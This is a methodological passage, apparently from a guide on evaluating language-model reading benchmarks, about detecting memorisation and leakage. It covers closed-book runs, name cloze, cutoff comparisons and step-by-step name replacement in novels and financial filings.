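Closed-book scores on SagaScale were low, from 3.8% to 11.7%, because Du and colleagues had already used four leading models to filter out questions answerable without the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.4% closed-book and 79.6% with the novel. The formula gives an r of 77%, so the estimated inflation is about 2 points.

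But Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the four models used for the filtering, so it had already got every remaining question wrong once. When Du and colleagues asked it again with the same prompt, it got a tenth of them right. Some of this may be luck or inconsistent grading, but it suggests that one closed-book run misses some of what a model knows. *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation* describes a stricter filter, which runs each question three times and rejects it if any answer is correct. Whether a model reasons before answering can also matter. Claude Opus 4 scored 4.0% when it answered directly and 10.0% when it reasoned first, though most of the other models that Du and colleagues tested both ways showed little difference.

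More recent scores on NovelQA are higher, but it is unclear how much they depend on memorisation. *MEMENTO* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, which has room for a million tokens, answered 71.9% of the open questions correctly with the full novel in its prompt. The best model Wang and colleagues tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 62.3%. *MEMENTO* argues that over 30% of NovelQA's books are unlikely to have been memorised because they "are not publicly released". This seems to be a misunderstanding. Wang and colleagues left the copyrighted novels out of their public download, but they had bought them online, as anyone could. Models can memorise copyrighted novels thoroughly, as the extraction of *Harry Potter* showed.

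### Guessing a masked name

A closed-book run shows that a model can answer some questions without being given the book, but not whether it learned the answers from the book. The name cloze task tests whether a model can recall the book's own text. Chang, Soni and colleagues introduced it in *Speak, Memory* (2023) to find out which novels OpenAI's models had memorized. They took passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained one character's name and no other names, masked the name, and asked the model to fill it in. They told the model in the prompt that it had seen the passage in training and had to guess.

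One passage, from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, describes a man and his family going out to plant yams after heavy rain. GPT-4 correctly answered "Okonkwo". The task is nearly impossible without already knowing the books. One of the researchers tried it using only the passages and got none right, and answering "Mary" every time would have scored 0.6%.

Chang and colleagues used 100 passages from each of 571 works of fiction, which cost about $400 in total. GPT-4 named 98% of the masked characters in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% in the first *Harry Potter* and 62% in *Pride and Prejudice*. It averaged 24% on novels from before 1923, but 2% on English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain. A tester could use these scores to choose books less familiar to the model, or to report results separately for familiar and unfamiliar books.

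A low name cloze score doesn't rule out source exposure, because a model can know the plot from summaries without knowing the wording. Name cloze also can't detect item contamination, since it doesn't use the test's questions. A correct name doesn't always prove that the model remembers the passage. When GPT-4 guessed wrongly, it was about four times as likely to offer a name typical of the books it knew best as one typical of the books it knew least. It will therefore sometimes get a famous character right by accident.

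Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, extended the method to any word that is hard to predict from its context. They used a small older model, BERT, to find such words, and counted a passage as memorised if the tested model recovered at least two of them. They tested this on passages from popular books and from books published in 2023, after the models' cutoffs. Character names still worked best overall. With names, the method flagged 75% of the popular passages for GPT-4, and 82% of the passages it flagged were from popular books. For Llama 2 70B, it flagged 30% of the popular passages. Some of the passages it missed may not have been memorised.

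Name cloze has done much worse on other kinds of document. Janicki, Kanoulas and colleagues (2026) tried it on scientific papers and Wikipedia articles from before and after the models' cutoffs in *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models*. GPT-4o filled in the masked name for 61% of the older papers and 50% of the newer ones, and for 80% of both the older and the newer Wikipedia articles. Across six models, name cloze and three other methods were hardly better than chance at telling old text from new.

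Two features of the experiment made memorisation harder to detect. The passages were about 500 characters long and could contain other names, which gave the models more to reason from. The "new" Wikipedia texts were later versions of the same articles, so the models had probably seen much of their content. But the results for papers are still a good reason not to treat a 50% score as proof of memorisation. Testers need to know what the model would score on similar text that it can't have seen.

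### Documents from before and after the cutoff

The same comparison helps interpret the closed-book score. Suppose a model scores 40% closed-book on novels from before its knowledge cutoff and 15% on similar questions about novels from after it. It can't have learned the newer plots in training, so the 15% must come from general knowledge and guessing. Up to 25 of the 40 points would be due to exposure. On multiple-choice tests, the score on newer novels is also a more realistic floor than the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

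The comparison depends on the old and new documents being alike in other ways, and often they aren't. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) uses recent novels, including Charles Stross's *A Conventional Boy*, published in January 2025. That novel is part of the Laundry Files series, so a model trained on earlier books in the series could answer some questions about it. Similarly, a company's latest annual report repeats much of the previous year's. In both cases the closed-book score on new documents will be too high, and the comparison will understate the effect of exposure.

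Comparing scores on older and newer books can also overstate leakage, because the newer books may be more obscure than the classics and the questions about them harder to guess. A tester can allow for this by comparing two models with different training cutoffs. Only the later model could have been trained on novels published between the two dates. If it scores 20 points higher than the earlier model closed-book on those novels, but only 5 points higher on novels newer than both cutoffs, about 15 points are probably due to exposure. Developers' stated cutoffs are only a guide, however. Janicki and colleagues point out that an old document may never have been in the training data.

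Researchers can separate source exposure from item contamination by writing new questions about the same novel, which the model can't have seen even if it knows the book. If the model does much better closed-book on the published questions than on new ones of the same kind and difficulty, the published ones have probably leaked. None of the above makes this distinction, because an old novel can come with an old set of questions.

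### Why a low closed-book score is not enough

A model that fails every question closed-book may still use memory when it is given the document. The question contains only a few words that could prompt recall, while the document contains thousands of sentences that may have been in the model's training data.

In another experiment, Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 250-word passage from a novel and asked when the book was first published. Its answers were off by an average of 0.6 years for the tenth of books it knew best, as measured by name cloze, and by 14.5 years for the tenth it knew least. Style and vocabulary can't date a novel to within a year, so GPT-4 had probably recognised the familiar books and recalled their dates. A closed-book run would have found no leakage, because nobody could answer "When was this book first published?" without the passage.

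The effect was much less clear when the answer depended on the passage itself. Chang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 how much time passed in each passage. Its estimates correlated with human estimates at 0.50 for the best-known tenth of books and 0.27 for the least-known tenth, but this difference was not statistically significant, and it disappeared when they compared the top and bottom fifths. Recognising a book may therefore help more with facts about the whole work than with close reading of a passage.

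Research on smaller models suggests why recall depends so much on the prompt. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) describes facts that a model had stored but couldn't retrieve with a particular prompt. Inserting part of the model's internal state from a different prompt could recover them. In Pythia-410M, this worked 96% of the time when the other prompt was about the same fact and 95% of the time when it was about another fact. So a wrong answer doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

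Extra text can also make recall worse. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) measured how likely three models were to correctly continue each of 50,000 passages of web text, with and without another document placed before it. The added document more often suppressed memorised text than brought it out. But the models could reproduce some passages only when another document came first, so a test without one would have missed them. The added documents came from other sources, whereas in a reading test the document may be the memorised text itself. That is closer to the experiment in which a longer excerpt from *Beloved* let Llama 3.1 70B reproduce far more of the novel.

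Testers can look for this kind of recall directly by giving the model the document with the relevant passages cut out. For the Clarissa question, they would remove every mention of the torn dress from the novel. If the model then does better than it did closed-book, the remaining text either helped it recall the answer or contained other clues. NovelQA is well suited to this because its annotators recorded the evidence for each answer.

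Some of NovelQA's published results come close to such a test, because about 18% of the evidence lies more than 130,000 tokens into a novel, where GPT-4 couldn't see it. GPT-4 scored 32% on open questions with evidence beyond the first 100,000 tokens, even though it could see some of that evidence, and 34% on the whole test closed-book. These scores show no sign that the rest of the novel prompted much additional recall. Having the novel in the prompt seems to have helped GPT-4 very little with questions about later chapters, although those questions may have been harder.

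## Replacing the names in a novel, step by step

If a closed-book run shows that a model can recall much of a novel, the tester can change the names and run the test again. This requires a replacement map, a table that pairs each original name and its variants with a substitute. The tester lists the names in the book, groups the variants of each one, chooses substitutes, and applies the map to the novel, the questions, the correct answers and the wrong options. They then search for any original names that remain, and someone checks that each altered question still has exactly one right answer. Replacing names is harder in a novel than in a paragraph because the heroine's name may occur a thousand times in a dozen forms, and the rare forms are easy to miss.

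### Listing the names and their variants

A named-entity recogniser can make a first list of the names in the novel. This program finds names in a text and labels each one by type, such as person, place or organisation. Someone who knows the book should correct the list and add any names that appear outside the story. Project Gutenberg files, for example, usually have the book's title and author at the top and often again at the end.

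The next step is to group the names that refer to the same character. Woolf's heroine is called "Clarissa", "Clarissa Dalloway", "Mrs. Dalloway" and, in the opening pages, "Mrs. Richard Dalloway". The last form contains her husband's first name, so if Richard Dalloway becomes George Pemberton, it has to become "Mrs. George Pemberton". Lucrezia, the wife of Septimus Warren Smith, is usually "Rezia". Clarissa's old friend Sally Seton arrives at the party as Lady Rosseter, her married name. The two names have no word in common, so a program that compares spellings will treat them as two people. Coreference resolution programs, which identify expressions that refer to the same person or thing, also make mistakes.

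The most explicit rules for a replacement map come from research on privacy. In *Privacy-Preserving RAG by Concealing Sensitive Information from External LLMs*, Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2026) wanted to send confidential documents to a commercial model without revealing whom they were about. They had DeepSeek-V3 write a replacement map for each document and refined its instructions over many rounds. Under the final rules, every form of a name gets a matching form of the substitute. If John becomes Mike, then "John Jordan" becomes "Mike Cruz" and "John's" becomes "Mike's". Each entry must also match the document exactly, including capitals and apostrophes, or the replacement program won't find the name.

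Related names have to change together. If Saudi Arabia becomes Qatar, its capital has to change from Riyadh to Doha. This makes places in a novel harder to replace than people. In *Mrs Dalloway*, Richard Dalloway sits in Parliament and Big Ben strikes throughout the day, so a tester who moves the story from London to Manchester must also change or remove Parliament, Big Ben, Westminster and Bond Street. It may be better to keep London and accept that it may help the model recognize the novel. Dates and figures usually matter less in a novel than in a company report, where they can identify the company.

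A language model can draft the map, but the draft needs to be checked. Almohaimeed and colleagues trained three small models to write replacement tables, and these scored between 75% and 78% on hiding all the sensitive names in a document. The researchers list document length and the number of sensitive names as the method's two main limitations. A novel is far longer than the documents they used and may have over a hundred names.

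### Choosing the substitutes

The tester can use placeholders, invented names, ordinary names, names from elsewhere in the same book, or famous names. For the first sentence of *Mrs Dalloway*, the results might look like this:

| Kind of substitute | Altered sentence |
|---|---|
| Placeholder | PERSON_17 said she would buy the flowers herself. |
| Invented name | Mrs. Tavrille said she would buy the flowers herself. |
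| Ordinary name | Mrs. Pemberton said she would buy the flowers herself. |
| Name swapped within the book | Lady Bruton said she would buy the flowers herself. |
| Famous name | Hermione Granger said she would buy the flowers herself. |

Placeholders go back to the 2015 reading test on stories from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Hermann and colleagues made its questions by removing a name or term from a summary of each story. They noticed that a program could complete "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?" without the story, because "cancer" often followed such words in the newspaper. To prevent this, they used a program to replace all expressions that referred to the same thing with one label, and to shuffle the labels every time it loaded a story. "ent212" could stand for Jeremy Clarkson one time and somebody else the next, so a model in training couldn't learn anything lasting about the label.

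A placeholder has no associations with real people, and a program can easily check that it appears wherever it should. But it also removes any information in the original name. In the Clarkson story, "the British broadcaster" became "the ent180 broadcaster", which no longer shows that the missing word is a nationality. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016) found in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* that such changes occasionally made a question very difficult or impossible even for people. One question they judged too hard asks whose plane crash officials blamed on pilot error and snow. The passage is a string of labels for passengers and places, so the reader can't tell which are people.

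Labels such as WOMAN_4 and CITY_2 would restore some of this information. The numbers should be random, since numbering characters in order of appearance would reveal who came first. When Chen and colleagues renumbered the labels in that order and retrained their system, its accuracy rose by 0.9 points on CNN and 0.6 on the *Daily Mail*. The order may have given the system a clue, or the system may have learned more easily from labels it saw more often.

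Invented names such as "Tavrille" are also unlikely to carry associations from a model's training data, and they keep the novel more readable than labels do. But a made-up first name usually doesn't indicate whether the character is a man or a woman, and a whole cast of such names sounds like fantasy, which doesn't suit a novel set in a London drawing-room in 1923. Unfamiliar names also tend to take more tokens. If a name that occurs 1,000 times needs three extra tokens each time, the novel grows by 3,000 tokens, which could push it over the model's input limit.

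Ordinary names of the same type are usually the best choice for a novel, because they keep the text natural and can preserve a character's sex, nationality, class and period. The tester has to pick them with some care, since two entities of the same type may not be interchangeable. *CUB* (2025), a test of how models use the text in their prompts, tried replacing answers with random entities that a recogniser had given the same label, but this worked poorly. For example, "2024" and "last year" can both be labelled "time", but they don't fit into the same sentences.

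They had better results when a language model proposed a plausible wrong answer in the same format as the original. If the proposal already occurred in the passage, they asked for another, up to 20 times. They replaced dates with random ones between 1900 and 2029, written in the original format. They judged about 90% of 200 examples adequate. Of the other 19, 11 had formatting problems, 4 had a substitute too close to the original, and 4 were excluded because of data errors or because the model never produced a usable substitute.

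If a language model picks the replacement names, it may keep choosing the same few. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) examines this tendency in 44,782 model-written stories and tries several remedies, including banning 20 names and having the model draft five sets of names per story. A tester who alters dozens of novels could avoid the problem by drawing names at random from birth records for the right country and decade, and rejecting any that already occur in the book.

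Even a well-chosen name differs from the original in several ways. *CineSubBench* (2026), a test based on film subtitles, lists gender cues, cultural associations, how common the name is, how it divides into tokens, and how familiar the character is. Any of these could explain a change in score after replacement. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026), a test of whether models can see through insincere politeness, addresses this by using two versions of the test with different replacement names. If the score falls by about the same amount in both, the choice of names probably didn't cause the drop.

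Swapping names within the book avoids the need for new ones. *WHODUNIT* (Gupta, 2025) does this with mystery stories and asks the model to name the culprit. The culprit in Arthur Conan Doyle's "A Case of Identity" is James Windibank. If he and Sherlock Holmes exchange names, the correct answer becomes Sherlock Holmes, and a model that answers "Windibank" is probably relying on memory. The swapped names also fit the period. But they still identify the book, and what the model remembers about Holmes now conflicts with the text. This conflict could lower a model's score even if the model reads well and did not rely on memory with the original names.

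Gupta also made versions with the names of *Harry Potter* characters, Hollywood stars and Bollywood stars, to test whether models could follow the plot despite their associations with those names. Famous names suit that test but are a poor way to remove leakage, because they bring in new associations. If Hermione Granger is suspected of murder, a model may favour another suspect because of how she appears in its training data.

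### Applying the map

The replacement program should match whole words and respect capitals, because a search that ignores both will find "Ned" in "opened". It should replace longer names before shorter ones. Otherwise, in a document that mentions both John Jordan and the country of Jordan, the man may end up with the country's new name. The program should also make all the replacements in a single pass. If it first changes every "Windibank" to "Holmes" and then every "Holmes" to "Windibank", both men end up as Windibank.

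The wrong options need the same name replacements as the text. Suppose the question asks who visits Harriet while she is sewing, and the options are Martin Hale, Hugh Whitbread, Richard Dalloway and Septimus Warren Smith. If only Martin Hale appears in the altered novel, a model can find the right answer by searching for the names. Any list of acceptable answers that the graders use needs the same replacements.

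The following passage, invented for the purpose, contains most of the common traps:

> Margaret Rose rose at six and found a man's glove on the stairs, marked E.R. Two of the guests, Edward and Eleanor Rose, had left at midnight. "Every Rose has a thorn," said Inspector Cole. "Ours is Ned," said Margaret.

Suppose the test includes three questions: Whose glove did Margaret find? Which guests seem to be her relatives? Which of them does she consider the thorn? The answer to the first and third is Edward, and the answer to the second is Edward and Eleanor.

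A hasty tester might give each person an unrelated new name, so that Margaret Rose becomes Catherine Marsh, Edward becomes Robin, and Eleanor Rose becomes Florence Dunn. To catch any remaining uses of the surname, they also replace "Rose" with "Marsh" and ignore capitals:

> Catherine Marsh crossed the marsh at six and found a man's glove on the stairs, marked E.R. Two of the guests, Robin and Florence Dunn, had left at midnight. "Every Marsh has a thorn," said Inspector Cole. "Ours is Ned," said Catherine.

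The most obvious mistake, "marsh at six", is the least harmful, because a reader can guess that it should be "rose at six". The other errors make the questions unanswerable. No guest has the initials E.R. any more. In the original, the words "a man's glove" ruled out Eleanor, but Robin could be a man or a woman. Catherine no longer shares the guests' surname, so nothing suggests that they are her relatives. Nobody can tell who Ned is, and the name gives a model that knows the original a clue to the book. The inspector's joke no longer makes sense, because marshes don't have thorns.

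A better map treats the surname as a separate entry and includes the nickname and the initials:

| Original | Substitute |
|---|---|
| Margaret | Catherine |
| Edward, Ned | Frederick, Fred |
| Eleanor | Florence |
| Rose (surname only) | Briar |
| E.R. | F.B. |
| Cole | Hayes |

> Catherine Briar rose at six and found a man's glove on the stairs, marked F.B. Two of the guests, Frederick and Florence Briar, had left at midnight. "Every Briar has a thorn," said Inspector Hayes. "Ours is Fred," said Catherine.

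All three questions work again. Frederick and Florence share a first initial, as Edward and Eleanor did, so the reader still needs the detail about the man's glove. The joke still works because a briar is also a thorny plant. But the closer the substitutes are to the original names, the easier it is for a model to recognise the passage. For most puns no substitute will work, and the tester has to rewrite the line or drop any question that depends on it.

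Woolf's novel has similar problems. Miss Kilman lost her teaching post in the First World War because she would not pretend that all Germans were villains, and her family, which came from Germany, once spelt its name "Kiehlman". If she becomes Miss Barlow, the old spelling makes no sense. Replacing "Kilman" with "Newman" and "Kiehlman" with "Neumann" would preserve the connection. The narrator also remarks that London has swallowed up millions of young men called Smith, so Septimus Warren Smith needs another very common surname.

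### Searching for what the map missed

After applying the map, the tester searches the altered book and questions for every original name and each part of it, this time ignoring capitals. They also run the recogniser again and check every name it finds that isn't on the list of substitutes. This can reveal a misspelt name or a nickname missing from the original list.

Two datasets show what happens when replacement is incomplete. Both use counterfactual rewriting to give models passages that contradict what they know, rather than to remove leakage, but their makers substituted names in much the same way.

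The first is the part of *CUB* built from Natural Questions, a collection of questions people typed into Google, paired with Wikipedia passages. Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026) report in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* that these passages replace the name only at its first mention. One was originally about Banquo, the murdered general in *Macbeth*. The altered version opens by introducing Lady Macbeth as the Thane of Lochaber, but further down the witches still speak to Banquo and Macbeth still has him killed. If a model answers "Banquo", the tester can't tell whether it remembered the play or read the rest of the passage. Lady Macbeth was also a bad substitute because she is already a character in the play.

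Ho and colleagues found that the true answer remained in 51 of the 139 passages they used for Llama 3.1 8B, 25 of 52 for Mistral 7B and 73 of 129 for Gemma 2 9B. The share in the whole dataset is probably lower, because they kept only passages where the model didn't give the substituted answer, and a model is presumably more likely to give the true answer when the text still contains it.

Replacing every mention would not have fixed all of these passages. In one, the first mention of "somatic" motor neurons became "autonomic". The passage then lists the alpha, beta and gamma types, which are somatic, so anyone who knows some biology can work out the original word.

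*Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents the second dataset, 99,094 questions and passages altered by a program. The program found the name that answered each question, drew another of the same type from a bank of 76,953, and replaced every exact match in the passage, ignoring capitalization. It did no coreference resolution, so pronouns and abbreviations stayed the same. For example, it replaced Saint Bernadette Soubirous, to whom the Virgin Mary is said to have appeared at Lourdes, with "Kiyomori", a Japanese man's name. If such a passage later mentions "Bernadette" or "she", those words will not match the new name.

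Replacing every exact match can also create nonsense. In a passage about the actor David Soul, "Chicago" became "Amritsar", which placed the Indian city in Illinois and produced a baseball team called the Amritsar White Sox. Ju and colleagues acknowledge both the missing coreference and the implausible results as limitations.

Another of their examples appears to be a plain failure. The question asks which island group uses the rufiyaa as its currency, and the new answer is Sri Lanka, but the altered passage still has the Maldives. All 200 passages in a random sample passed their quality check, which tested whether the new name was present, the old one was gone, the text had changed and the length was similar. But the sample came only from the half of the dataset based on SQuAD, and the Maldives question is in the half based on TriviaQA. The check also looked only for the exact wording of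 the old name, so it could not have found a nickname or a surname used alone.

These passages are short, and the program rejected any that contained the original name more than ten times. A tester can't apply that rule to a novel, where the main characters' names occur hundreds of times. The tester also has more chances to make a mistake and can't discard the book after finding one.

### Checking the questions

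Once the leftover names are gone, someone who hasn't read the original should answer the questions from the altered text, because a reader who knows *Mrs Dalloway* may fill in missing information from memory without noticing. Reading a whole novel takes days, but if the annotators recorded the evidence for each answer, as they did for NovelQA, the reader can start with those passages and look further only when something is unclear.

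The reader should also check whether a new name gives any question a second correct answer. Suppose the tester renames Peter Walsh "Hugh Hale" and forgets that the book already has a Hugh Whitbread. A question about what Hugh says at the party then has two possible answers, even if the tester has replaced every mention of Peter Walsh.

Some checks can be automated. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* tested whether applying its maps backwards restored the original text. This catches cases in which two characters received the same new name, or a new name already belonged to someone else. The maps covered names, aliases, and titles that contained names. The researchers then had models review the altered questions without seeing the answers. They dropped 17 questions that depended on a name or had problems they couldn't resolve, and kept 508. They compared the original and altered versions on the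 same 508 questions, so dropping the others could not affect the comparison.

Models are inexpensive reviewers, but one that has memorized the source text might answer a broken question correctly. It would be safer to have people check at least a sample, including every question whose answer is a name or depends on a family relationship.

Chen and colleagues carefully read 100 of the altered questions about CNN stories and found problems in 25. Eight had coreference errors so serious that the researchers considered them unanswerable. In one of these, the program had given a student fraternity two different labels, so the question asked which rapper had cancelled a show for "entity280", while the article described a show for "entity249". The other 17 were ambiguous or so hard that the researchers didn't think people could answer them with confidence.

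The replacement may not have caused all 25. Hermann and colleagues generated the questions automatically from summary points, and some may have been unclear with the original names too. To find out, a tester can give one group of readers the original version and another group the altered one. If a question is harder in the altered version, the replacement has probably removed something readers need.

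### Key entity replacement in ∞Bench

The best-known use of the method on whole novels is in ∞Bench, where Zhang and colleagues called it "key entity replacement". They listed the study-guide websites SparkNotes and CliffsNotes as sources for the novels, so language models have very likely seen the source material in training.

The researchers did the annotation themselves. They decided which names were prominent enough to replace, and made the same changes in the questions, answers and summaries. At least two other annotators checked each annotation. The researchers warn that the work was tiring and that some errors probably remain.

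Three English tasks use the same altered novels. One is summarizing the book (103 examples), one is answering open questions (351), and one is answering multiple-choice questions with four options (229). The annotators need only one map per book, which saves a lot of work, but a missed name can affect all three tasks.

The open questions mostly ask the model to combine or filter details from across the book, such as how much a character spent on lunch in total, or what colour dress a character wore at her second meeting with someone. Few study guides would include such details. Replacing the names probably matters more for the summaries, which contain much the same information as a study guide.

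Replacing only the prominent names leaves other clues. If a tester did this to *Mrs Dalloway* and left Septimus Warren Smith or Lady Bruton unchanged, a model could still identify the book. A book's title can also identify it. Zhang and colleagues kept the beginning and end of overlong novels because they assumed these would contain important information such as the title. If an original title remained there, changing the characters' names would have done little to disguise the book.

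∞Bench describes the replacement only for novels. The benchmark also has a dialogue task based on film and drama scripts, in which the model must supply a character's name that the researchers have masked. This resembles the name cloze task, so a model that has memorized details of the film could do well without following the dialogue.

The scores from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. On the multiple-choice questions, Kimi-Chat scored 72.5%, GPT-4 scored 67.2% and Claude 2 scored 62.9%. YaRN-Mistral, a small open model, scored 28.0%, barely better than guessing. GPT-4 had the highest score on the open questions, at 22.2%.

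Zhang and colleagues didn't report how the models scored on the same novels with the original names, or on the questions without the text. Kimi-Chat scored 72.5%, but it might have scored 75% or 90% on the unaltered books, and some of the 72.5% may still have come from memory. The published averages combine the altered books with the obscure novels that kept their original names, so comparing the two groups would require separate scores. Even then, the scores could differ because the obscure novels were easier or harder to read. To measure the effect of the replacement, a tester would have to run the same questions on both versions of each altered book.

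## Replacing names in financial filings and research papers

After a tester replaces the main names in a financial filing or research paper, many other details can still identify the document, and the tester can't change some of them without also changing the answers. An annual report describes a real business whose products, executives and results also appear in the press and in rivals' reports. A research paper describes a method that other papers cite by name. A novel's characters, by contrast, are invented, so changing Clarissa Dalloway's name contradicts nothing outside the book.

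### Details that identify a company

Hiding a company's name does little to conceal its identity if the text mentions its products. Glasserman and Lin (2023) point out in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis* that most language models would connect a headline about a new iPhone with Apple, even if another name replaced Apple's.

In *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus*, Greve and Sablica (2025) describe subtler clues in the transcript of a January 2015 earnings call, in which managers of the chip maker AMD presented its results to investors. Even with the company's name, web addresses and executives' names hidden, many language models can identify AMD, because the managers mention a "Financial Analyst Day" on May 6 in New York. Each detail is unremarkable, but few companies match all three. The managers also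 mention "Friday, March 13", which narrows down the year. A tester who changes such a date has to make sure the weekday still fits.

Exact figures are harder to deal with, because many questions about a filing ask for them. Here are three versions of a passage about an invented company:

> Original: Halvorsen Foods earned $630 million on revenue of $4,200 million in 2023. Revenue in 2022 was $4,000 million.
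>
> Placeholders: FIRM_1 earned NUMBER_1 on revenue of NUMBER_2 in DATE_1. Revenue in DATE_2 was NUMBER_3.
>
> Rescaled: Larkfield Foods earned $819 million on revenue of $5,460 million in Year 2. Revenue in Year 1 was $5,200 million.

With placeholders, a model asked for the latest revenue can only answer "NUMBER_2", and it can't calculate revenue growth. In the rescaled version, the tester multiplies every amount by 1.3, so a model that has memorized the original revenue of $4,200 million gets the answer wrong. But revenue still grows by 5% and profit is still 15% of revenue, so a model can still answer questions about those percentages if it has memorized them.

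Rescaling the amounts in a filing is a form of counterfactual rewriting, since it changes the correct answers. The accounts still add up, apart from small rounding errors, but only if the tester rescales every amount. If the chairman's letter mentions "nearly $4.2 billion" in sales, that figure has to change too, and so do the amounts in charts. Earnings per share must change by the same factor if the number of shares stays the same.

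### Why finance researchers hide names

Researchers in finance began hiding names to deal with a different problem, look-ahead bias. To test whether a model can pick stocks, they give it old headlines and calculate what the trades it recommends would have earned. If the model's training data extend beyond the date of a headline, they may include what happened next. This makes a strategy seem more profitable than it could have been at the time.

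Glasserman and Lin illustrate the problem with the headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow", which is neither good nor bad news. A model trained on text reporting that the earnings were poor may label it bad news, which is look-ahead bias. A model trained only on text showing that Google generally did well in 2019 may label it good news. They call this interference from general knowledge the distraction effect. It can make predictions better or worse, whereas look-ahead bias can only make them seem better.

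In a prediction test, the correct answer lies outside the document. Greve and Sablica give the example of a model that assesses Boeing's risks from a 2018 filing using what it knows about the later 737 MAX scandal. That knowledge would unfairly improve the prediction, but it wouldn't help with a reading-test question such as how much debt the filing reports. A model that had memorised the filing but knew nothing about later events could have a large advantage in a reading test. It would have no unfair advantage in predicting those events, because the filing is in its prompt anyway.

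Sometimes a document states the outcome that researchers want to predict. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026) deals with reports in which stock analysts set a target price for a company's shares. The researchers hid the company's name, the target price and any words saying whether the target had gone up or down. They kept the other financial forecasts and the analysts' explanations. In a reading test, hiding the answer would make the question impossible to answer.

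The same researchers also scored the reports with nothing hidden, with only the company hidden, and with only the target price hidden. Reading tests could use a similar design, altering only the names, only the figures, or both, to show which change affects the score.

Removing details from a text also harms prediction less than it harms reading tests. A model can often tell that news is good from a sentence full of placeholders, but it can't report a figure that the tester has removed. Testers therefore need to adjust methods from finance somewhat before using them in reading tests.

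### Simple placeholders

Glasserman and Lin used a program to replace company names in news headlines with "Blahblahblah". It took each company's official name, removed endings such as "Inc", and compared the rest with every stretch of the same length in the headline. It replaced any stretch that scored above 80 on a similarity scale from 0 to 100. It then tried shorter stretches, to catch names like "Costco" for "Costco Wholesale Corporation", and looked for abbreviations such as "IBM". Finally, it looked up as many as 20 of the company's products and services in a Google database and replaced those too.

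The method still leaves obvious clues. One altered headline reads "'Halo Infinite' delayed, will not debut with new Blahblahblah; Blahblahblah stock slips". The program replaced the names of Microsoft and its Xbox console but left Halo Infinite, a well-known Microsoft game. It also hid only the company the model had to judge. In a headline about merger talks between AMD and Xilinx, it hid AMD and left Xilinx, so a model that remembers the merger can fill in the missing name.

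Surprisingly, hiding the names improved the trading results. Glasserman and Lin used GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021. From January 2015 until then, trades based on Thomson Reuters headlines with the names hidden earned an average of 13.84 basis points (hundredths of a percent) a day, compared with 10.74 for the originals. (Their text gives the difference as 4.37, but that is the difference between the standard deviations.) For headlines they collected from the web, the averages were 30.97 and 25.08, although chance could more easily explain that difference. For headlines after September 2021, neither difference was statistically significant.

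Glasserman and Lin concluded that distraction hurt more than look-ahead bias helped, since look-ahead bias can only help. One headline was about Pfizer's plan to buy Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 classified this as bad news for Allergan with the name in the headline and good news without it. Allergan's shares rose 6% in the next trading period, but the deal collapsed six months later and the shares fell 15%. GPT-3.5 may have memorized the collapse, which didn't help predict the next day's price.

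Training data about a company could also cause errors in a reading test, for instance if the model gives last year's revenue instead of the figure in the document. Replacing the name might then prevent some of these errors as well as some correct answers recalled from training. So a score that stays the same or rises after replacement doesn't prove there was no leakage.

A single label such as "Blahblahblah" can work in a headline about one company, but an annual report may name dozens of companies and people, and the reader has to tell them apart. In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a named-entity recogniser to give each entity in an earnings call its own label. Apple became "ORG_1" and its chief executive Tim Cook became "PERSON_1". The recogniser also replaced ordinary words such as "today" and "annual" with date labels. On average, it marked 19%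 of a call's text as entities. Glasserman and Lin had tried a recogniser from the same software library on their headlines and rejected it because it often missed companies and removed important content.

Wu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *CAME*, hid only the company's name when they asked models to forecast the next quarter's revenue for 12 large technology firms. The prompt kept the exact quarters, the currency and the full revenue history since 2018. The researchers warn that a model might still recognise the company from these details. For example, ASML was the only one of the 12 whose figures were in euros. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, found that models could often work out hidden companies and dates from the surrounding text.

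A difference between results with and without names is hard to interpret on its own. *Transformer-based CoVaR* (2026) estimates how much risk a bank in distress poses to the financial system, using news about eight large banks. Its estimates with the banks' names visible differed by roughly 12–14% from those with the names hidden. The names may have let the model use knowledge of later events, or hiding them may have removed useful information.

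### Entity neutering

Engelberg and colleagues proposed a more thorough method in 2025, which they call entity neutering. A model keeps altering the text until another model can no longer identify the company. Wu, Yang and colleagues used the following version on earnings calls:

1. A language model replaces identifying names and details with placeholders.
2. An independent model reads the result and guesses the company and the date of the call. It succeeds if its guess at the name scores at least 75 out of 100 for similarity to the real one, or if its date is within seven days. If it fails on both, the text is finished.
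3. If it succeeds on either, the first model paraphrases the text to remove recognisable wording.
4. The independent model guesses again. If it still succeeds, a new round begins with instructions to hide more. After three rounds, the researchers keep the last version, even if the model can still identify it.

In a 2024 Apple call, this process changed "Please note" to "Please be aware" and "SEC", the US securities regulator, to "the regulatory body". A recogniser would not change "Please note", because it isn't a name, but a model might remember a company's standard phrases.

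Mullins, summarizing the original method, reports that in tests on more than 500,000 financial news articles, ChatGPT and other models identified the company no more often than by chance after neutering. For articles they couldn't identify, the models gave the original and altered text the same judgment of good or bad news more than 90% of the time. Wu, Yang and colleagues found that neutering hid companies much better than placeholders alone on earnings calls, too, but both methods also removed information that helped predict outcomes.

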